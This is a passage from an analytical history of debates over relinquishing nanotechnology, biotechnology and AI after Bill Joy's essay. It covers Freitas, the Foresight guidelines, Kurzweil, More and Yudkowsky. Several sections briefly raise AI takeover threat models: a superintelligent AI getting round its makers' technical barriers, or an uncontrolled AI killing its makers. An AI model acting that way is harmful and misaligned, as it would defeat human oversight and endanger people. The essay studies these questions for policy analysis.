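Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could detect all of these early enough to respond. His calculation for gray dust is much less reassuring than the others. The sky would go from 1 percent dark to fully dark in about three and a half hours, so defenders who relied on measuring sunlight would need their countermeasures ready beforehand. He proposed sweeping the air with a worldwide net carried by nanorobots, with each pass taking about 24 hours. He noted that dust made so purely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen would be very difficult to design, and that its growth would level off once it blocked the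 sun.

The 20-month estimate also assumes inefficient machines. Drexler had calculated that energy losses might in theory fall to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousandth of the figure Freitas used. Replicators that efficient could do the same damage with the same warming in under a day. Freitas answered that nobody knew how to design them, and that enzymes had not come close to that efficiency after billions of years of evolution. His answer is reasonable for the early years of the technology but offers little assurance about later ones.

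An attacker might also build up replicators quietly and then switch them from copying themselves to killing. Freitas thought defenders had to catch them while they were still multiplying. He estimated that checking every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year would take 10²¹ monitoring nanorobots with a total volume of about 1,000 cubic metres, small enough to fit in a large house. Somebody would have to control these devices, which would routinely enter every cell of every living person.

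He recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with artificial life in nonbiological hardware, by which he meant replicators that forage for themselves. Software simulations could continue, since he considered them essential preparation. He exempted biological replicators because the NIH guidelines already covered them and, he wrote, the whole world tacitly accepted those guidelines. But biologists had written the guidelines to prevent accidents, and the guidelines had done nothing to stop Soviet work on engineered germs. He also asked for continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth by satellite and a long-term research programme on defences.

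Freitas therefore came closer than the Monterey group to what the biologists did in 1974. He named a narrow kind of experiment and asked everyone not to do it, an approach Kurzweil called fine-grained relinquishment. This was also easy to ask for, because nobody in 2000 could do the experiment.

### Rules for the willing

The Foresight Institute's voluntary rules bind only those who accept them, so they include incentives to accept. Insurers would charge compliant developers less, and responsible companies would keep advanced tools away from anyone who refused to sign up. Governments and companies that broke the rules would lose access to markets and patents. These incentives could work while compliant companies are ahead, but they give those companies no leverage over a government that develops nanotechnology by itself.

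In a 2003 law review article, Reynolds compared three policies: prohibiting nanotechnology, leaving it to the military in secret, and regulating it modestly while civilians did the research. He preferred modest regulation. The comparison helps show that Foresight feared secret military development as well as a ban. Secrecy might keep designs from terrorists, but it would give the technology to people whose job is to make weapons, and it would alarm rivals who could not see the work. In 1986 Drexler had warned that the Soviet Union might attack if it suspected such a programme. Civilian research is easier for outsiders to watch, but it also spreads knowledge to more people, so modest regulation is the best of the three policies only if the worst misuse remains difficult for a small group.

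Some of the doubts came from inside Foresight. Pat Gratton, a senior associate, used categories from the writer Jane Jacobs and found virtually no "Guardians" among the members, who were mostly idealists and traders. In a post that Foresight excerpted, Gratton expected this to make them neglect concerns that would come naturally to a Guardian. Critics of Asilomar had similarly complained that the people who wanted to do the experiments had written the rules.

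Later versions of the guidelines moved away from replicators. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating assemblers, which would be needlessly complicated and inefficient. Small fixed machines could pass parts to larger ones along an assembly line, and a machine removed from it would be as inert as an unplugged light bulb. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) presented the paper as an answer to excessive fear of gray goo.

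Version 4, which the Foresight Institute issued the same year, turned the rules into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rated themselves from 0 to 5 on each item. It told developers to design manufacturing systems without self-replicating machines, and to avoid such machines except in approved and controlled circumstances. This rule was better than the one of 2000 because a company that can make the same products without replicators gives up almost nothing by agreeing not to build them, and an inspector doesn't need to judge whether a replicator is safe enough. Self-scoring was a weak way to enforce it, since a careless company could give itself full marks.

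By 2006 Jacobstein was more candid about the limits of guidelines and built-in controls, writing that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most of them and that defence might need an artificial immune system. He accepted Joy's point that such a system might attack what it was meant to protect, but replied that the human immune system has the same fault and is still worth having. Kurzweil, in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (2006), agreed that safeguards against accidents did not remove the threat of gray goo.

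Jacobstein thought agreements on nuclear weapons had worked better than the biological weapons convention, but noted that the nuclear agreements dealt with scarce raw materials, whereas nanotechnology would use carbon, which is everywhere. He also admitted that Foresight had struggled to get organisations to adopt its guidelines, because the guidelines openly discussed long-term risks and possible regulation. This was a poor result for a scheme modelled on the NIH rules, whose great strength was that nearly everyone followed them.

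If factories need no replicators, the main danger is what the factories make. Jacobstein mentioned large quantities of cheap and very strong conventional weapons. The safeguards of 2000 were aimed at self-replication, so they would do nothing about such weapons. Lewis, who proposed an Asilomar-style conference for nanotechnology in 2009, also thought the emphasis on replicators had been misplaced.

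Many chemists had doubted from the beginning that the machines were possible. In news stories excerpted by the Foresight Institute, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley called Drexler's vision "the silly side of nanotechnology", and George Whitesides of Harvard said that nobody could build a self-replicating robot of any size. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, compared worrying about runaway nanomachines to worrying about the side effects of time travel. Christine Peterson, Foresight's president, replied that the critics were attacking a proposal nobody had made, and that most of them discussed only what people could do at present.

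No one is publicly known to have built a self-replicating assembler, or the molecular factory that Drexler and Phoenix proposed instead. Laboratories do make carbon nanotubes, fold DNA into shapes and move single atoms with probe microscopes. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, counts this work as nanotechnology but not as atomically precise manufacturing, because none of it can build large objects to a programmed design. No developer has yet had to choose between following Foresight's rules on replicators and building a profitable machine that breaks them.

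## Replies from Kurzweil, More and other technologists

Ray Kurzweil, who had set off Joy's worries in 1998, usually ended up defending him when other technologists said that self-replicating machines were impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, his reply to Joy in the magazine *Interactive Week* in October 2000, Kurzweil (2000) accepted the dangers but thought Joy had chosen the wrong remedy.

### How much to give up

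Kurzweil considered three levels at which people might relinquish technology. The first was to give up all of it, as Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted. Kurzweil thought this neither desirable nor feasible. The second, which he took to be Joy's proposal, was to give up whole fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil favoured the third, fine-grained relinquishment, as he had in his letter to *Wired*. He gave two examples, both from nanotechnologists: the Foresight Institute's rule against replicators that can live in nature, and a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions.

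Kurzweil thought nobody could give up nanotechnology as a whole because engineers in every industry were making things smaller, through many projects with different goals. He expected nanotechnology to be the inevitable result. This is a good argument against banning all work on very small things, but a weaker one against banning assemblers. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange of letters, he reported a consensus among nanotechnologists that self-replication would be achieved by the 2020s, if not sooner. Engineers have since made transistors far smaller without producing an assembler. If assemblers require a long, deliberate effort, as Freitas believed, people can choose not to make that effort while the rest of the field continues.

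Kurzweil also argued that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations, and would mean telling cancer patients that their treatments were cancelled. The economic argument applies mainly to anyone who stops alone. If everyone stopped together, all would be poorer but nobody would fall behind, so its strength depends on whether anyone could enforce a ban.

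He again warned that a ban would drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is some evidence for this, but the Soviet Union could pay for dozens of facilities. A terrorist group would have to manage without the published research, suppliers and trained graduates that a legal field provides. The danger seems greatest if a ban comes after most of the hard work is done, because a small group then only has to copy it.

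Kurzweil supported his case with a passage arguing that modern technology is a single system, so people can't remove the bad parts and keep the good ones. Only afterward did he say that Kaczynski had written it, much as he had done in the book that alarmed Joy. He agreed with Kaczynski that benefits and risks are deeply entangled. This counts against broad relinquishment, but it is also a problem for fine-grained relinquishment, which assumes that people can remove at least some of the bad parts. The two views are compatible if benefits and risks are entangled in whole fields but not in particular designs. That is plausible for a replicator that feeds in the wild, since no factory or hospital needs one, but less so for the genome of a deadly virus, which could be used to develop a vaccine or to kill people.

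Kurzweil at first accepted the rule against replicators, but by 2005 he wanted two exceptions. One was for probes sent to other planetary systems. The other was for a nanotechnological immune system, which he thought would eventually have to copy itself to keep up with the threats it faced. Freitas thought that non-replicating factories, put in place beforehand, could make enough defenders.

Besides fine-grained relinquishment, Kurzweil recommended regulatory oversight, defensive technologies and computer-assisted police surveillance. He noted that intelligence agencies were already scanning telephone calls for key words. Kurzweil (2004) wrote in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* that stopping GNR would take a totalitarian system, but his alternative also required the authorities to watch people closely.

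### Computer viruses as a test case

In his reply of October 2000, Kurzweil used the computer virus as his precedent and mentioned neither Asilomar nor the Baruch Plan. Computer viruses were man-made, copied themselves, and had not existed a few decades earlier. Some people had feared that they would become sophisticated enough to destroy computer networks. Instead, programmers had developed what he called an immune system. He estimated, without giving a source, that the damage from viruses was much less than 0.1 percent of the benefit people got from computers and communications.

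The claim that malicious software does damage equal to at most a tenth of 1 percent of the value of computers and networks has held up better than one might expect. In June 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine through the networks of large shipping and drug companies, and the White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion. That would be a tenth of 1 percent if computers and networks were worth $10 trillion, about an eighth of the world's output that year. They were probably worth more, but the damage from all other attacks would also have to fit under the limit.

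But the cost of computer viruses does not show whether a similar defence would work against a plague. Kurzweil anticipated the objection that computer viruses do not kill people, and argued that this strengthened his case. Because the viruses are seldom deadly, he reasoned, more people are willing to write and release them, and others are fairly relaxed about fighting them. He expected a "vastly more intense" response to anything that could kill many people.

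He is probably right that most people who write computer viruses for fun would not release smallpox, so there would be far fewer attackers. But that is not very reassuring, because Joy was worried about technologies that would let a single person who wants to kill cause a catastrophe.

People fighting a computer virus have several advantages that people fighting a germ would lack, however intense their response.

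| Task | Against a computer virus | Against an engineered germ |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a remedy | Often takes hours or days | Usually takes months or years |
| Delivering it | Programmers send it over the network that spread the virus | Factories have to make it and clinics have to give it to people |
| Stopping the spread | Users can disconnect their machines | People still need food, care and company |
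| Testing the defence | Programmers can infect spare machines | Doctors cannot infect people with something lethal |
| Recovering | Users restore their files from a backup | Nobody can restore the dead |

Programmers also improved their defences by trial and error. A new virus usually did some harm before anyone wrote a program to stop it, and the next defence was better as a result. Kurzweil himself wrote in 2005 that people could not rely on trial and error against dangers to the whole species.

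By 2005 Kurzweil had noticed other problems with the comparison to computer viruses. Software ran emergency call centres, hospital monitors and aircraft, so a computer virus might kill people. Programmers had developed their defences in an industry with almost no regulation, whereas biologists had to follow rules that slowed them at every step, and he concluded that he could not be as confident about biology. He had listed regulators among the protections in 2000, but now he also worried that they would delay the people developing defences.

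In 2004, Kurzweil also argued that programmers had controlled computer viruses because the necessary knowledge was widely available to responsible people. He thought restricting it would have slowed the defenders and helped the attackers. In 2005, he and Joy argued for restricting knowledge about influenza.

### Kurzweil's later use of Asilomar

By 2005 Kurzweil was also citing Asilomar, writing that biologists had strictly followed the guidelines and that nobody had reported an accident in the 30 years since. He thought that short, well-defined moratoriums like the one on gene splicing might occasionally be necessary, though probably not in nanotechnology. But he did not recommend the same approach for AI, arguing that something more intelligent than its makers would find a way round any technical barrier they put up. The best he could suggest, which he admitted was vague, was to develop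 AI openly, in a free market and in a society with good values, so that it would reflect those values.

Kurzweil was more hopeful in his December 2014 *Time* essay, "Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence", where he offered Asilomar as a model for keeping AI safe. He wrote that its guidelines had worked very well and that biotechnology had had no significant problems, accidental or intentional, in 39 years.

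This gives the guidelines too much credit. For part of that time Soviet scientists were using gene splicing to make better weapons, and Kurzweil had mentioned Soviet work on engineered germs in 2005. He might answer that the Soviet Union never attacked anyone with them, but the guidelines were not the reason. The lack of accidents is also weak evidence that the guidelines worked, since the danger turned out to be slight. Nor does the example address his earlier worry about AI, because the Asilomar rules were for bacteria, which do not look for weaknesses in a laboratory's safeguards.

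Kurzweil attended a conference on AI at Asilomar in 2017. He cited his part in it in April 2023, when he explained why he had not signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Kurzweil (2023), in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, objected that the letter's threshold, anything more powerful than GPT-4, was too vague, and that those who paused might fall far behind those who did not. The biologists of 1974 had avoided the first problem by naming particular experiments. They faced some of the second problem, since any laboratory that ignored the moratorium could have got ahead, but they paused anyway. Kurzweil had adopted the Asilomar guidelines as a precedent, but not the moratorium that led to them.

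In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) again called the 1975 guidelines successful. He thought some principles from the 2017 conference had already influenced companies and governments, but he also thought it very difficult to usefully restrict any fundamental AI capability. He doubted that people would want their own side to observe a ban on autonomous weapons if hostile forces did not.

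He found more encouragement in the history of nuclear weapons. When he was growing up, most people around him assumed that nuclear war was almost inevitable, and he took its avoidance as evidence that people could use AI and nanotechnology responsibly. But governments only refrained from using nuclear weapons, and several have kept large stocks of them. Each also had a selfish reason to hold back, because its enemy could retaliate, and the threat of retaliation cannot deter a runaway replicator.

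### Max More and the spread of nuclear weapons

The philosopher Max More drew a gloomier lesson from nuclear weapons. He had helped found the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation that wants people to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In May 2000 he replied to Joy in the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, calling relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling".

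More observed that nuclear weapons had spread even though they were terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He did not see how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group from working on GNR, which promised huge benefits as well as weapons. He argued that six billion people, many of them badly in need of those benefits, would not agree to give it up.

Nuclear weapons have spread much less than people once expected. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Eight countries had them when More wrote, and North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006, became the ninth. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union.

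Kennedy was giving a warning, so he may have chosen high numbers, and some of the countries he had in mind might never have built a bomb anyway. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, but it is hard to separate the treaty's effect from that of American promises to defend allies. Still, many countries that could have built a bomb have not done so for half a century. Governments failed to stop the spread completely, as More said, but that doesn't mean they achieved nothing.

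Inspectors can look for the plants that enrich uranium or make plutonium, but anyone who has a program can copy it for almost nothing. The nuclear record therefore gives little hope of containing dangerous software that is already in circulation. It is more relevant to software not yet written, if writing it takes large, expensive computing centres that inspectors could find.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five countries to keep their bombs, so it is a precedent for limiting who has a technology rather than for giving it up.

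Max More thought partial restraint would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to the hateful and the power-hungry. He accepted fine-grained relinquishment where a safer design was available, but he expected reckless developers to refuse even that. He therefore wanted open societies to develop these technologies faster, along with defences against them.

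The nuclear evidence on this is mixed. Germany and Japan have gone without nuclear weapons for decades and nobody has conquered them, but both have American protection. Russia invaded Ukraine after Ukraine gave up its warheads, although Ukraine had never been able to launch them independently. Going without a weapon seems safest for a country with a well-armed ally. Relying on such an ally would not help if every responsible country were expected to give up the technology.

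More objected on moral grounds that Joy had reasoned like Pascal, who recommended believing in God because belief requires little sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. Relinquishment would be an obvious choice if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the chance of extinction, but More thought it had practically no chance of success. He also thought the sacrifice would be enormous because the same technologies might cure most diseases and even ageing, and he called ordinary death a "serial extinction" of humanity.

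In 2000 the world had about six billion people, and more than 50 million died each year. A rise of one percentage point in the chance that everyone dies is equivalent, on average, to about 60 million deaths. So a year's delay would have been worth accepting to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even if technology would otherwise have prevented every death that year. A real delay would have led to far fewer deaths, since no technology was about to abolish death, and anyone who also cares about future generations will think extinction much worse. The appeal to lives lost is therefore convincing only if relinquishment would hardly reduce the risk at all.

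More said he would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued knowledge and human self-improvement more than mere survival. This preference is coherent, but most people who would bear the risk do not share it.

### Brown and Duguid on society's brakes

Joy had written that people were being carried into the new century with no brakes. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that he could not see the brakes because he was looking only at the technology. They argued that societies, through courts, regulators, markets, protest movements and professional networks, shape technologies as much as technologies shape them. Forecasters who leave these out tend to be wrong. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer promised that uranium would heat houses and power cars. As late as 1974, experts were predicting that the United States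 would have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100.

Their main example was genetically modified food. In the late 1990s both supporters and opponents thought it was unstoppable. Within a few years European regulators had put up barriers, Indian protesters had attacked seed companies, and American grain merchants were turning away loads that might contain StarLink, an engineered corn. Licensing StarLink had earned its owner less than $1 million, and dealing with the contaminated crops was costing it hundreds of millions.

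This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that technology follows its own course whatever people do, but a weaker answer to Joy, because these restraints worked on companies that needed customers and a good reputation. A government making germs in secret or a man with a grudge has no customers to lose. Consumers also stopped the things they disliked, which were not necessarily the most dangerous.

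Brown and Duguid also doubted that self-replication was as unstoppable as Joy feared, since anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings. A virus that kills its host too efficiently destroys the conditions it needs to spread, and early artificial replicators would work only in carefully controlled conditions. People could therefore limit replication by changing the environment, as they had done with sanitation. Like Kurzweil, they cited computer viruses, but they gave social habits more credit for containing them than he did. Users follow rules of conduct, warn one another and can unplug their machines, and cures spread through the same connections as viruses.

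This argument has been sound so far for nanotechnology, but it is less reassuring about germs. A virus that takes weeks to make people ill can spread widely before it kills anyone, and people who design a virus as a weapon do not need it to survive afterwards.

Brown and Duguid were too confident in their claims about robots. They thought computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language and common sense of a five-year-old, and they cited a meeting of robotics experts in 2000 who rated the possibility that robots would displace humans at zero on a scale from zero to five. AI systems now converse fluently and write much of the software people use. Although Brown and Duguid had warned against extrapolating from current technology, they in effect did so themselves by assuming that the machines of 2001 would improve only slowly.

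They did not want anyone to be complacent. Delay and caution could be useful, they wrote, and new dangers required new institutions, like those Americans had set up in the early twentieth century and again at the start of the atomic age. They also hoped that Joy's warning would help prove him wrong by prompting people to act in time. In practice, their position was close to Joy's by then, since his newspaper articles had called for international bodies, legal liability and compulsory insurance. They disagreed with him most clearly about personal refusal, which they thought a weak response to so large a threat.

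### Dertouzos on foresight

Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, objected that Joy was asking for judgments nobody could make. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), he gave examples of inventions that turned out differently than their makers intended. Engineers built shared computers in 1963 to split the cost of a $2 million processor, and they built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, to avoid buying more machines. Both mattered instead because they let people share information. He added that people could not agree even in hindsight on whether cars or nuclear power had been good for society, so they could hardly decide in advance which technologies to forgo.

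If consequences are that hard to foresee, however, nobody can say that the research is safe either. The biologists of 1974 had treated such uncertainty as a reason to wait. Dertouzos wanted people to stay vigilant and stop when danger was imminent, but recognising imminent danger takes some of the foresight he thought people lacked, and a technology that copies itself might leave little time to act. Kurzweil, who also rejected Joy's remedy, pointed out that nobody has to predict every use of a technology to see the danger in letting every college laboratory make new germs.

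In his reply to Kurzweil, Dertouzos argued that the balance between good and evil uses of a technology matches the balance between good and evil people, which stays fairly constant. This may be true of the number of uses, but Joy was concerned about how much harm each one could do. Even if only one person in a million is murderous, that person could kill far more people with a plague than with an axe.

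Dertouzos also thought there was no basis for saying whether machines would ever become intelligent. Kurzweil was closer to the truth on this question, but their disagreement had little effect on what they recommended. Both supported ethical guidelines, regulatory oversight, defensive technologies and computer-assisted surveillance.

### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 Joy and Kurzweil agreed that the genome of the 1918 influenza virus should not have been published. Scientists had reconstructed the virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the American government had put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. *A recipe for destruction* (Kurzweil and Joy, 2005), their joint article in *The New York Times*, called publishing the genome "extremely foolish".

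Kurzweil and Joy compared the genome of the 1918 flu virus to the design of an atomic bomb, which no responsible scientist would publish, and argued that the genome was more dangerous in two ways. First, building a bomb from a design requires plutonium or enriched uranium, but making the virus requires no rare materials, and someone could take a shortcut by adding the published genes to an ordinary flu virus. Second, they estimated that a bomb in a modern city might kill up to a million people, while a highly contagious and deadly virus could kill tens of millions. Because there was no scarce material to control, they wanted to protect the information itself.

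Kurzweil and Joy proposed that scientists share the virus's full genome only with colleagues who gave suitable security assurances. Scientists could still study the virus and publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might help explain why it was so deadly. The journal *Science* had required the genome's release as a condition of publishing the research. Kurzweil and Joy called for international agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications, and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses. They conceded that it was rather late to withdraw this genome.

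This was fine-grained relinquishment, applied to publication instead of research. It seems to conflict with Kurzweil's claim of the year before that open knowledge had kept computer viruses under control. The two views are compatible if computer viruses and flu have different defenders. Thousands of programmers can help stop a computer virus within days, so secrecy would shut out many useful people. Far fewer laboratories can turn a flu genome into a vaccine, and a trusted group of them could share it privately. But somebody would have to decide whom to trust, and scientists in poorer or unfriendly countries might well be left out.

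In February 2004, Kurzweil was still describing Joy as an advocate of giving up whole fields. In 2005, he reported a private email in which Joy said people had misread him and he had never intended broad relinquishment. According to Kurzweil, Joy suggested prohibiting self-replicating nanotechnology, for example, and wanted regulation light enough to keep most of the benefits. In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* (2006), Kurzweil wrote that he and Joy both rejected giving up whole fields.

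Joy's public statements mostly fit this account, though he seems to have left it to Kurzweil to state it outright. The *Wired* essay was vague enough to support either reading, and in *Libération* he asked for a ban only on "unlimited" nanotechnology. In 2006 he told Huang that handling some information differently could greatly reduce the risk without costing people much of their ability to innovate. His investments are perhaps better evidence. In 2000 he said he would not work on nanotechnology, but by 2006 he was a venture capitalist whose firm had set aside $100 million for new materials. He also praised the "incredible properties" of carbon nanotubes.

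Joy and Kurzweil still differed about defence. Joy's firm had raised $200 million for work on biodefence and pandemics, so he did not think defence was useless. But he told Huang he did not know how society would defend itself if everyone, including people of bad intent, had the tools for curing diseases. He also wondered whether a perfect immune system would be a disadvantage, because a species that nothing could harm would stop evolving. Kurzweil thought defenders could stay ahead if society made defence its highest priority.

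## Friendly AI writers on why AI could not be halted

Many of Joy's critics doubted that intelligent machines were coming or would do much harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky opposed giving up AI even though he thought such machines were coming and might kill everyone. He was a research fellow at the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute wanted to build Friendly AI, his term for an AI designed to have and keep benevolent goals, before anyone built another kind.

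Yudkowsky (2001) devotes most of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length paper, to how to design a Friendly AI. In the policy section that follows, he responds directly to Joy's essay. He uses nuclear weapons as an example but mentions neither the Baruch Plan nor Asilomar, and he argues mostly from general reasoning about who could stop AI rather than from history.

### One defector is enough

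Yudkowsky distinguished AI from technologies such as cloning and genetically modified food, whose opponents can succeed without stopping every laboratory if they keep the technology from becoming common. A strong enough backlash, for example, might keep human cloning secret, expensive and rare even if somebody did it. He called AI and nanotechnology catalytic technologies, meaning that relinquishment fails if anyone develops them even once. An AI able to improve its own design might quickly far surpass human ability, and it might then be too late to correct a mistake.

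Joy had written that "we" must relinquish these technologies, and Yudkowsky objected that humanity is not united enough to be a "we". He argued that if humanity could decide not to develop AI, it could much more easily end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy. In his view, the United States and most other nations might at most adopt an official policy against AI, and the rest would keep developing it.

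The comparison with hunger is a little unfair, because feeding everyone requires a great many people to act and keep paying, while halting AI only requires the people able to build it to refrain. They might manage to agree if they work for five governments and a few companies, but not if they include everyone with a computer. The argument therefore depends on how many people could build an AI, and Yudkowsky expected that number to grow.

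### Cheaper computers

In March 2001 a single chip could do about a billion operations a second, and that speed was doubling every couple of years. Yudkowsky did not know how much computing power an AI would need, but he thought that more power would make up for less insight. He pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line that was far above the human level but slowly falling. The best AI projects were a row of peaks below it, and somebody would build an AI when the line touched the highest peak.

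If governments banned AI but chips kept improving, AI would keep getting easier to build. It would come within reach of nations that ignored the ban, then of factions, then of a lone hacker, and eventually it might emerge by accident. To halt AI permanently, governments would also have to halt progress in computing.

He regarded making an AI Friendly as a problem of design and understanding, which faster chips would not make easier. So the longer the world waited, the less a builder would need to know to make an AI, and the more likely it was that the builder would not know how to make it Friendly. He concluded that the best time to build a Friendly AI was shortly after computers became powerful enough to run one.

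This reasoning leaves out what people might learn in the meantime. Better chips may not help with Friendliness, but years of study might, and a halt to building AI would allow time for that. Yudkowsky expected a ban to stop the study too, because it would cripple academic discussion of Friendly AI and drive every project out of public view. A clumsy ban might well do that, but biologists continued to study safety during the 1974 moratorium.

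There would also be a period when only large organisations could build AI, before it came within reach of factions and hackers. A halt during that period would need relatively few parties to agree. Yudkowsky gave good reason to think that a halt would get harder to maintain every year, but he did not show that nobody could start one.

### Who would build AI under a ban

Yudkowsky argued that if AI research became illegal or disreputable, the most advanced project would be far more likely to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cared less about Friendliness. He thought people should give up developing a technology only if delaying it by a few years was worth letting someone who ignored the ban get it first.

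Without a ban, he thought careful developers could keep up with careless ones. He predicted that even a rushed project would spend less than a tenth as many hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. But if computing power became so abundant that developers could evolve an AI by trial and error instead of designing it, Friendliness would take most of the work, and a project that skipped it would win. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in that case, but not a hundred.

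The prediction about working hours came from an untested theory. Developers now train very large neural networks, whose inner workings they only partly understand, which is closer to what he feared than to what he hoped for.

The people who obeyed a ban would plausibly be more careful than those who broke it. But the ban would also slow the rule-breakers, who, like the underground researchers Kurzweil warned about, would lose the support of a legal field. Yudkowsky agreed that a ban would considerably slow AI relative to computing power. He counted this as a harm because he expected the delay to bring in less capable builders.

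### Nuclear weapons as a test case

Yudkowsky would not believe anyone who claimed they could turn the whole planet away from computing until that person had persuaded it to give up nuclear weapons, "which have few or no civilian uses".

This is a reasonable challenge. Nuclear weapons frighten almost everyone and are hard to make, while nearly everyone has a use for computers. Governments attempted something like his test with the Baruch Plan in 1946, when only one of them had the bomb, and failed. That failure would have been better evidence for him than an imaginary experiment.

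The test is also harder than a halt to AI in one way. Governments with nuclear weapons would have to give up something they already rely on to deter attack, whereas in 2001 nobody had an AI of the kind he feared. The many countries that never built a bomb are a closer comparison, and they are evidence against both his pessimism and More's similar argument from the spread of nuclear weapons. A bomb also protects its owner, while an AI that nobody controlled might kill its makers along with everyone else, so a government that believed in this danger would have a selfish reason to hold back.

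The world has survived nine countries getting nuclear weapons, but if AI really is catalytic, an agreement to halt AI development would fail even if it worked as well as nuclear non-proliferation.

### The arithmetic of a failed halt

On a mailing list in April 2001, Eugen Leitl sided with Joy. He compared people who wanted to build AI to parents who let their children play Russian roulette, and said he did not need to be certain of disaster to think that trying was a terrible idea. He wanted everyone to "hold the horses until we're ready", but did not insist on relinquishment.

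Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, replied that nobody can remove every risk to humanity's survival, so people should choose the course with the smallest total. He thought that Joy could not tolerate any such risk, and would therefore prefer a 1 percent chance of complete safety and a 99 percent chance of a 60 percent risk to a certain risk of 20 percent. The total risk of the first option is

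0.01 × 0% + 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%,

which is nearly three times as high as 20 percent. The 99 percent stood for the chance that a halt would fail and that rogue factions would build AI or nanotechnology in secret.

The sum is correct, but the answer depends on the numbers he put in. Let p be the chance that a halt succeeds, f the risk if it fails, and g the risk of going ahead. If success removes all the risk, a halt is safer whenever (1 − p) × f is less than g, which means that

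p > 1 − g/f.

With his figures, the halt's chance of success, p, has to be more than 1 − 20/60, or two thirds. *Creating Friendly AI* used harsher figures, giving the halt a 5 percent chance of removing all risk and a 95 percent chance of leading to a 90 percent risk. The overall risk is then 85.5 percent, and a halt would need a 78 percent chance of success to be worth trying. Other figures give very different answers.

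| Risk of going ahead | Risk after a failed halt | Chance of success a halt needs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | More than 78% |
| 20% | 60% | More than 67% |
| 20% | 30% | More than 33% |
| 50% | 60% | More than 17% |
| 20% | 20% | Any chance at all |

Yudkowsky's figures were hypothetical, chosen to illustrate the mistake of treating a 60 percent risk and a 20 percent risk as equally unacceptable. People do make that mistake, but he gave no evidence that Joy had. Joy never put the chance of a successful halt at 1 percent, and he thought verification would be difficult but possible. Someone who believes a halt has a 70 percent chance of working can accept all of Yudkowsky's other figures and still reasonably prefer a halt.

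The sum also leaves out the option Leitl had asked for, a delay until people were better prepared. In the sum, a halt can end only in complete safety or in a failure that makes matters worse. If a delay were certain to hold and gave researchers time to cut the risk from 20 percent to 12 percent, it would be better than going ahead. If it might instead collapse and leave a 60 percent risk, it would need a better than five in six chance of holding. That is a demanding condition, but whether it can be met depends on what governments and researchers can do, not on an emotional intolerance of risk.

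A delay also leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers, and Yudkowsky was thinking mainly of nanotechnology. He wanted Friendly AI to come first because he expected it to help people handle nanotechnology safely, whereas he thought success with nanotechnology would do much less to make AI safe. This was a good reason to hurry if assemblers were close, as Joy also believed. Nobody is known to have built one in the 25 years since, so a long delay would not yet have exposed people to this danger.

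Leitl had asked whether waiting was too much to ask. Yudkowsky answered that it was, unless Leitl could explain why slowing down lowers risk in as much detail as Yudkowsky had explained why it raises risk. It was fair to ask for an explanation, but Yudkowsky was putting the burden of proof on the person who wanted to wait, whereas the biologists of 1974 had put it on those who wanted to go ahead.

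### Why no law could check an AI's goals

Yudkowsky opposed regulation as well as relinquishment. He thought an inspector could fairly easily check compliance with the Foresight Institute's rule about encrypting a replicator's blueprint, and might, with more trouble, confirm that an AI had certain design features. But nobody could check whether the programmers had deceived themselves about their own motives while teaching the AI what was good. He compared such regulation to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, divided into parts that work independently. Programmers who understood the idea would do it anyway, and the rest would write code that only looked modular. He did not believe anyone could write an enforceable law that would guarantee a Friendly AI.

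He also expected legislators to choose bad rules. The proposals he had heard all involved some unbreakable restraint, like the laws in Isaac Asimov's stories that forbid robots from harming people. He thought such proposals treated the AI as an enemy trying to escape, when the task was to build one that did not want to do harm. He wrote that if an AI stopped wanting to be Friendly, its makers had already lost.

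A review board of eminent scientists did not appeal to him either. He thought it would be useful only if there were so many leading projects that at least one was less competent than the board, and meanwhile it would impose its ideas on all the others. He preferred to rely on the brightest researchers having the most advanced projects.

His objection to inspection applies to a law that certifies an AI as Friendly. It is much weaker against a halt, because an inspector would only have to find out whether somebody was building an AI, whatever its goals. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan to outlaw private and national uranium mines had the same advantage. A law also doesn't have to guarantee safety to be worth having. The NIH's rules on gene splicing didn't, but they were a sensible precaution while biologists knew so little.

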